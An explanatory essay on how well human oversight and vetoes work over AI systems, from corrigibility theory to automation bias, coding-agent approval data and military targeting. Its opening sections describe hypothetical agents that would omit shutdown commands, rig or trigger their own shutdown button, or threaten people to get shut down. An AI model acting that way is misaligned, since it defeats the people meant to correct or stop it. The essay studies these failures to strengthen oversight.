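Utility indifference adjusts the shutdown reward for each action so that the agent always expects as much from shutdown as from carrying on. The agent then shuts down when somebody presses the button and has no incentive to change the chance of that happening. But it also has no incentive to keep other machines under control. If it were writing software for heavy construction machinery, it would leave out the shutdown command if that saved even the slightest effort.

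Indifference also creates a strange incentive. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so carrying on would be worth 10. The adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent prefers to build the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might do something destructive whenever events go badly, so that people press it.

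### Formal proposals since 2015

Later work has tried to meet these requirements in several ways. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off instead of doing harm if it escaped human control. This deliberately gives up the third requirement. The obvious objection is that such an AI might threaten people to make them shut it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

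Thornley's own approach removes the agent's preferences between histories of different lengths. The agent still tries to do well in whatever time it has, but has no reason to extend it. Thorstad writes that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds, and that the agents came close to the best possible scores on the researchers' measures of usefulness and neutrality about length.

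Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness leaves out a loss. In one grid world, the agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent often presses it and collects more coins, while the neutral agent chooses at random between the long game and the short one. The neutral agent still counts as fully useful because it is scored only against the best result for a game of the same length. The loss grows without limit as more coins become available in the longer game.

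*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that Thornley's method does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent acts as if it is certain to survive a shutdown command even when the chance is tiny. Its alternative converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that this meets the first three of the 2015 requirements and the last, and that an extension deals with successors. In 2023, Carey and Everitt proposed two more requirements, that the system should keep people informed enough to know when to request shutdown and that shutting down should not itself cause harm. *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves both to the original goal. Keeping people informed is crucial for an opaque system, because people rarely request shutdown when nothing seems wrong.

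*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that its design is exactly corrigible in a single round of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a version of the game in which the players don't see everything. Over many rounds, and for agents that create other agents, the probability of violating a requirement stays below a bound if the system has learned its safety values to within a small error and plans almost optimally. This is progress on the specification, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the system has learned its values, which is hard to check in an opaque system.

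### Authority and effort

In the off-switch game, the human makes mistakes at a fixed rate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of organisations in which how much the human knows depends on how hard she works, and her effort depends on who has the final decision.

An organisation is choosing among projects whose value nobody knows at first. The AI finds out what they are worth with probability q, and the human does so with probability h, which rises with her effort. The organisation gets B from the project it would prefer and a smaller amount, αB, from the one she would prefer. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know the values, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. The organisation can therefore expect

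- hαB + (1 − h)qB if the human has authority
- qB + (1 − q)hαB if the AI has authority

If h were the same in both cases, the AI should have authority, because it would choose the organisation's favourite whenever both knew the values. But the human works less hard when the AI is likely to overrule her, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.9 and the AI finds the values 60% of the time. The human gets 1 from her favourite project and 0.5 from the organisation's, and the effort of finding the values with probability h reduces her payoff by h²/2. She then chooses to find them 70% of the time if she has authority and 40% of the time if the AI has it. The organisation expects 81 if she has authority and about 74 if the AI does. With no AI, she would find the values every time and the organisation would get 90.

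These numbers make her effort very sensitive to the AI. If her effort were less sensitive, a better AI would simply help. A perfect AI should have authority, but the model shows why accuracy alone can't determine who should have it when the AI is imperfect. Athey and colleagues describe cases in which an organisation would choose a less reliable AI than it could build, or one biased towards projects the human dislikes, to keep her working.

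The model is not based on data, and it assumes that everyone knows q. The basic version also assumes that the AI chooses what the organisation wants whenever it knows the values. An organisation that buys an opaque system may not know how reliable the system is or whose preferences it serves.

### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers usually divide decisions between people and machines case by case. In a method called "learning to defer", a system makes some decisions itself and passes the rest to a person. Online platforms do something similar when software removes obviously forbidden posts and moderators judge the doubtful ones.

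Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the human should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to pass on case x when

P(human is right | x) ≥ P(most likely answer is right | x)

This is essentially the break-even rule e < 1 − p applied to each case, since the human's chance of being right is 1 − e. An organisation can also include the cost of the human's time. Training the two parts together helps because a classifier with limited capacity can then focus on the cases people find hard.

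The method requires past cases with the human's decision and the correct answer for each. A hospital may have such records, but a navy often can't establish whether a boat it stopped was hostile. The system must also identify the cases where the human is better than it is. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a rejector can be optimal only if it can pick out exactly those cases. The more fine-grained the human's expertise, the more of it the rejector has to capture, and it may eventually capture enough to make the human unnecessary.

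Even the best rejector, the part of a system that decides which cases to pass to a human, will generally make mistakes if the human relies on information the system can't observe. Suppose the system is right about a certain kind of radar track 80% of the time. In half of these cases, the officer has spoken to the boat's crew by radio, and she is right 99% of the time. In the other half, she is right 55% of the time. Her average is 77%, which is lower than the system's, so a system that doesn't know about the radio calls will never pass her these tracks, and what she learned from the crew goes unused. If it passed her only the tracks where she had spoken to the crew, the two together would be right 89.5% of the time.

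Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the human's judgement with the machine's when they have different information. The officer would then have to judge every track, so the navy would lose the time that deferral was meant to save. When the human and the machine use the same evidence, the usual method of combining their judgements counts it twice. In an experiment with 28,997 human classifications of images, the classifier whose confidence best matched its accuracy never produced the best combined predictions. The classifier with the best-matched confidence did produce them in a test with skin lesions, where the machine saw the image and a simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

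## How people use the final say

A human veto improves a machine's decisions only if the person using it makes few enough mistakes. Psychologists and economists have measured these mistakes in flight simulators, hospitals and courts. They find that people often approve bad decisions and also block good ones, although some people do far better than others.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, when one's own check would show the error. Its two forms are usually called commission errors and omission errors, the terms Green (2022) uses in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it. The screening officer makes one if she approves the interception of a boat whose fishing nets are visible on camera. An omission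 error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. She makes one if she ignores a hostile boat on her own radar screen because it isn't on the list.

Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it because they tended to miss events it did not flag. They also followed its recommendations when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

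The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever a machine can do and leave the rest to a person, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skills needed to take over because they no longer practise them. A more reliable machine can make both problems worse because it fails less often.

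People also have reasons unrelated to attention for following advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with the recommendations reducing the judges' liability for mistakes. The officer may have a similar incentive, because she can blame the list if she approves a harmless contact but not if she dismisses a hostile one.

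### What a review is worth

If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, acting on the whole list of 50 without review gives a total error score of 60, as before, counting each false alarm as 1. A reviewer lowers the score by 1 for each harmless entry she dismisses and raises it by 9 for each hostile entry she dismisses.

| Reviewer | Harmless entries dismissed | Hostile entries dismissed | False alarms left | Misses | Total harm |
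|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 60 |
| Careful | 28 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 41 |
| Hurried | 6 | 1 | 36 | 3 | 63 |
| Perfect | 42 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The hurried officer does more harm than no officer at all. A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so to break even she would have to dismiss nine harmless entries for every hostile one, but she dismisses only six. Dismissing entries at random would remove 5.25 harmless entries for every hostile one, the ratio on the list, so her judgement is barely better than chance. If a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, she would reduce the total harm from 50 to 48.

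Her approval rate is a poor measure of her value. She approves 43 of the 50 entries. A colleague who also approved 43 but dismissed seven harmless contacts would bring the total down to 53.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments used different scales, so the team converted the differences into standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

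That average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

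Organisations usually buy a system when they expect it to outperform their staff, and in those cases a human reviewer tends to lower accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who wants the reviewer as insurance. The data do not support the further inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to a superior AI working alone, and people with a superior AI still did 0.74 standard deviations better than people without one.

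Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

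Both meta-analyses compare the combination with a winner chosen after the results were known. An organisation has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly, so the analyses make the combination look worse than it would in practice. The pooled results also measure average performance, whereas a navy may want a veto mainly to prevent a rare disaster.

### Radiologists

Many of these experiments included students and online workers, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Some assessments used the X-ray alone, while others added an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, which had not seen the clinical histories, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while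 giving them the clinical history did.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same image.

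Suppose the odds of pneumonia were even before anyone looked at the X-ray, and a shadow on it raises them to four to one, or 80%. If the AI's assessment and the radiologist's are based on the same shadow, the odds should stay at four to one. A radiologist who treats the AI's assessment as independent evidence multiplies the two and gets 16 to one, or 94%. If she also halves the weight of the AI's evidence, which here means taking the square root of its odds, she gets eight to one, or 89%. She is then overconfident even though she trusts the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who underweights the AI would still be better off than without it, but counting shared evidence twice can leave her worse off.

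They conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance. Learning to defer tries to automate this sort of division. The experiment measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. A participant who saw something the five had missed would therefore have been marked wrong.

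### Judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happens when bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override an algorithm. The algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention before trial. The judges make the final decision and frequently overrule the recommendation.

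Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges would not look less skilled just because they preferred to detain more people.

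On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The law in that city allows bail judges to consider a defendant's characteristics only if they bear on the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that judges care about other things. The results were similar when the team counted only violent crimes or only missed court dates.

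The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more on factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

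These findings support letting some people keep a veto, but an organisation would have trouble choosing who should have one. The best judges were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience. The main difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Identifying them required outcome records and random assignment, which a navy is unlikely to have.

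### Large errors and a little knowledge

Students in an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its advice. The researchers, who summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students had help from either a statistical model or human estimates, which gave almost identical advice for each profile. When they had to accept the advice as it stood, 66% preferred the model. Letting them adjust it raised this share by seven percentage points.

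The students' adjustments made the predictions of maths scores less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to make a smaller change. This is evidence against the assumption that gross mistakes will be obvious to whoever holds the veto. However, predicting maths scores is very different from deciding whom to attack, and the students may have had little information that would reveal a large error.

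*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment on a security decision with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Members of the public are poor substitutes for trained officers, but the pattern suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make a reviewer more likely to trust it too readily.

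### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents provide a much larger record of people using a veto. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Since most commands are harmless, a careful user might also approve 97% of them.

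Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was preparing to use instead of routine human approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

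The testers rejected just six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have had to read every request.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The result covers only one kind of obvious danger, mixed in with many routine requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

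By mid-2026, many users had given up part of their veto. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance.

New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. These users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and sometimes interrupting it, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. The figures don't show whether they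 interrupted at the right moments.

### Green's objection

Governments commonly require human review as a condition for using algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policies on such review and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct at three times the actual rate. The second is that requiring review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the blame falls on the clerk or judge who approved the decision rather than on the officials who chose the system.

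Green cites a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court praised the accuracy of such tools but also warned of their errors, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it may only support a decision the judge would have reached without it, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

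The first flaw is real but not universal. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of their algorithm's errors, and a tenth of the bail judges outperformed their algorithm. The second flaw can occur even if people are not bad at reviewing, because an agency can be falsely reassured whenever nobody has checked how good its reviewers are. But Green's evidence for this flaw is mostly examples, which cannot show how many bad systems agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised human review.

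Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and to win public approval before using it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that review fails easily but think better design can make it effective. They would judge review by how much harm it prevents and divide it among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a system designer looked for a gradual decline across thousands of them. The navy could likewise have an analyst search a year of records for a shortage of slow boats, which the officer could hardly notice in one day's list.

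The two positions are closer than they look, because Green's criticism applies to people who review individual decisions as they are made. However, Gaube and colleagues have not yet shown that organisations that follow their framework suffer less harm.

### Ways to improve a review

The simplest proposal is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first in *To Trust or to Think*. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other. Agarwal's team had some radiologists assess each patient first without the AI and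 then with it, and found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. Deciding first may therefore reduce deference without teaching people how to combine the machine's opinion with their own.

Judging contacts without the machine's advice would also take the officer much longer. She would have to judge all 1,000, because even with the scores hidden, an entry's presence on the list is advice. At a minute each, that would take nearly 17 hours. The navy could instead mix the 50 entries with 50 randomly chosen contacts from outside the list. That would double her work, and the extra contacts would include one of the two enemies missing from the list only about one day in ten.

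Planted test cases are good at exposing very weak review. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors would miss three in a row once in a thousand times, while someone who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would miss all three about 65% of the time. Measuring a good reviewer's success rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 cases. Anthropic's experiment measured attention and did not test whether people become more careful when they know that some cases are planted. Planted cases can cover only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and they need safeguards. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing, but a navy would have to make sure that nobody could launch an interceptor at an invented boat.

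More evidence supports reviewing fewer cases, though most of it is indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse as the number of requests grew. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, although they may reject one because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results, but the experiments that did so may also have differed in other ways.

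Suppose the officer has time to examine only the 25 lowest-scoring entries, which include 24 harmless contacts and one hostile one. If she is as accurate as the careful reviewer, she will dismiss 16 of the harmless contacts and has a one-in-eight chance of dismissing the hostile one. The expected harm falls from 60 to about 45, so checking half the entries brings almost four-fifths of the benefit. But nobody checks the other 25 entries, and the benefit depends on the system's ranking. If the system scores slow boats too low, the hostile contact near the bottom may also look the least suspicious to her.

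Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Telling people whether their decisions were right may work better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentatively better results in studies that gave participants this feedback. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when people also received feedback and with losses when they did not, perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. The reanalysis compared different studies, so it cannot establish that feedback caused the improvement. Feedback also requires someone to find out the right answer, which a navy often cannot do.

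Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct among defendants hardly changed.

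## When machines choose what people look at

A better reviewer makes fewer mistakes about the 50 contacts on her list, but she can't use a veto to add any of the other 950. Economists studied this weakness long before targeting software existed, because agencies and subordinates also write lists for other people to choose from.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which an agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed level of spending. If the fallback is bad enough, the agency can get voters to accept a much larger budget than they want.

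The same reasoning applies to a commander who receives a single proposed response to an attack. Suppose responses run from 0 to 100 in order of force. Her ideal is 50, and she likes a response less the further it is from 50. If she rejects the proposal, the measures already in place continue, and these rank at 20. That is 30 points from her ideal, so she prefers any proposal between 20 and 80. A system whose ranking favours force can propose 79, which is 29 points from her ideal, and she will approve it. She is right to approve it by her own preferences, but the result is only one point closer to her ideal than if she had rejected it.

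If doing nothing amounts to q, where q is below 50, she prefers any proposal between q and 100 − q.

| Doing nothing amounts to | Strongest whole-number proposal she will approve |
|---|---|
| 40 | 59 |
| 20 | 79 |
| 5 | 94 |

The worse the outcome of doing nothing, therefore, the less a veto protects her. Her protection also depends on who estimates that outcome. Suppose it is really 20, but the same system supplies the threat assessment and puts it at 5. She would then approve a proposal of 94, which is 44 points from her ideal and worse for her than doing nothing.

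A system could produce this result without being designed to favour force. Training it to maximise the number of threats destroyed could be enough, if nothing in the objective rewards restraint. The damage depends on how far the system's priorities are from hers. A system that proposed 52 would leave her almost no worse off, even if it had complete control of the agenda.

The commander could avoid this outcome by amending the proposal to 50. She would also do better if a second adviser with different priorities could make an offer. She would prefer 45 to 79, so the first adviser would have to come closer to 50 to win. More options from the same system might not help, because if it offered 79, 88 and 95, she would still choose 79.

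### Formal and real authority

The model assumes that the commander can tell where each proposal falls on her scale, but often she can't. Aghion and Tirole (1997) address that case in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows more. A manager who knows nothing about the available projects does best to approve what a well-informed subordinate recommends, provided their interests are reasonably close. She can overrule him but has no basis for doing so. Athey and colleagues built their comparison of human and AI authority on Aghion and Tirole's model.

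Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. If the screening officer has time to investigate only ten entries herself and passes the other 40 on trust, she has formal authority over 50 interceptions but real authority over at most ten, and nobody asks her about the 950 unlisted contacts.

### Checking the unlisted contacts

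Two hostile contacts are among those 950 every day, so even a perfect reviewer who dismissed all 42 harmless entries would miss 730 enemies a year. She couldn't tell this from her results, because eight of her 50 entries would turn out to be hostile whether the system missed two enemies a day or 20.

The navy could find out by having someone investigate five unlisted contacts a day, chosen at random. Each has a 2 in 950 chance of being hostile, so the expected number of finds is

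5 × 2/950 = 1/95 a day

or about one every 95 days. A year of checks would find about four of the 730. As a way of catching enemies this is hopeless.

A random check gives every unlisted contact the same chance of selection, whatever score the system gave it. If slow boats make up most of the missed enemies, they will tend to make up most of the finds. Checking the contacts ranked 51st to 55th would probably catch more enemies if the ranking were roughly right, but it would never find a hostile boat ranked 900th. The estimate of missed enemies would still be rough. With four finds in a year, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 5.3 missed enemies a day, which is narrow enough to rule out 20 a day.

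Analysts who already suspect slow boats can find enemies faster by checking only those. If 100 of the unlisted contacts are slow boats and both enemies are among them, five random checks a day within that group would find one enemy every ten days on average. But this works only for a blind spot that somebody has thought of, so the navy would want to keep some random checks across all unlisted contacts. It would also need a way to establish whether a contact was hostile, such as sending a patrol boat to look.

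### Predictive policing and its feedback loop

Unlisted contacts cause a further problem if engineers retrain the system on what the navy investigates. The new training data would contain many aircraft and few slow boats, whatever was at sea. Researchers have studied this effect in predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime is most likely so that commanders can send patrols there. The forecasts rely on police records, which contain only crimes the police learned about.

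In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, to records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread across much of the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few poorer and largely non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts shifted further towards the same areas.

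This was a simulation, and drug offences are an extreme case because police find most of them by looking. Victims report burglaries, by contrast, whether or not a patrol is nearby.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the mechanism with an urn that starts with one red ball for neighbourhood A and one blue ball for neighbourhood B. Each day, police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, each one's share of patrols eventually settles at a level set by luck in the early draws. Half the time, one neighbourhood ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

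A real difference in crime produces a more extreme result. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of its days in A and 50% of its days in B. If p is A's share of the balls, red balls enter the urn at a rate of 0.6p and blue ones at 0.5(1 − p). The number of red balls grows by a larger percentage than the number of blue ones, so A's share eventually approaches 100%. The police would end up ignoring B although it has almost as much crime.

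Ensign and colleagues correct this by recording each find with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of the balls. The two rates become 0.6p(1 − p) and 0.5(1 − p)p, so p(1 − p) cancels from their ratio, and A's share settles at 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. Without such a correction, adding crimes that residents report weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it.

Field evidence is more favorable to the software. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) compared days in Los Angeles when patrols followed the algorithm with days when they followed analysts' maps, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Mohler and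 Brantingham helped found PredPol, so independent trials would carry more weight. The arrest comparison also doesn't show whether both methods sent patrols to the wrong places, since the analysts worked from similar records.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used software to propose targets in Gaza on a scale that human analysts could not match. A system called the Gospel reviews surveillance data and recommends buildings and equipment as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until 2023, said that the system generated 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, up from about 50 a year previously. In early November 2023, about four weeks into the next war, the military said that the division using the Gospel had identified more than 12,000 targets. The official figures don't show how many of the targets came from software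 alone.

Public knowledge of a second system, Lavender, comes mainly from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved its wide use after a check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

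The military rejects this description and says it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must independently verify that every target meets the legal definition.

No outsider has been able to inspect the system, so the dispute remains open. If the officers are right about the figures, one person would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to review all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. An error rate of 10% across the list would mean that 3,700 men were wrongly marked, and a reviewer could hardly recognise them in 20 seconds. If the military is right about the database, the database may still influence which men analysts examine first, but a thorough independent check would catch many more errors than a 20-second review.

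The officers told the reporters that commanders had set one of the priorities themselves by deciding how many civilian deaths were acceptable in a strike on a junior militant. The military also disputes this. A list of names can't determine that number, and a reviewer who checks only whether a man belongs on the list never considers it.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to images and video. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that this kind of software had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, the US military had not previously said this publicly about individual strikes.

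Maven had a much larger role in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command stresses that humans made the final targeting decisions.

The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. So even a model's developer may be unable to say what the model contributed to a target list.

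Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has since made plans to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. If a language model affects how Maven ranks targets, replacing it could change which targets people look at first without anyone rewriting a targeting rule. Commanders could test for this by running old cases through both models and comparing the lists.

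Figures from 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). These figures are too old to describe the system the military used in Iran. Accuracy at recognising objects is also weak evidence that a system ranks the right ones highest.

### The Minab school strike

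The school strike that relied on outdated intelligence took place in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war, while the school was in session. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, and NPR has confirmed that the preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. Other counts of the dead are higher.

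NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account of how the school became a target, which current and former US officials gave anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and the main US targeting database still classified it as a military site. Some analysts had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The military fed the misclassified site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

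Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Earlier accounts had also blamed people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the initial rush to blame AI as mistaken. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with a 2015 US attack on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 US attack that killed ten civilians.

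These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People supplied the wrong classification, Maven passed it on in a list of recommendations, and some staff apparently assumed the software had checked it. NDTV's headline goes further than the officials, who described excessive reliance on AI as one of several causes. No public evidence shows that Maven or a language model found the school or mistook it for a base, or that the site would have escaped attack if people had compiled the list by hand.

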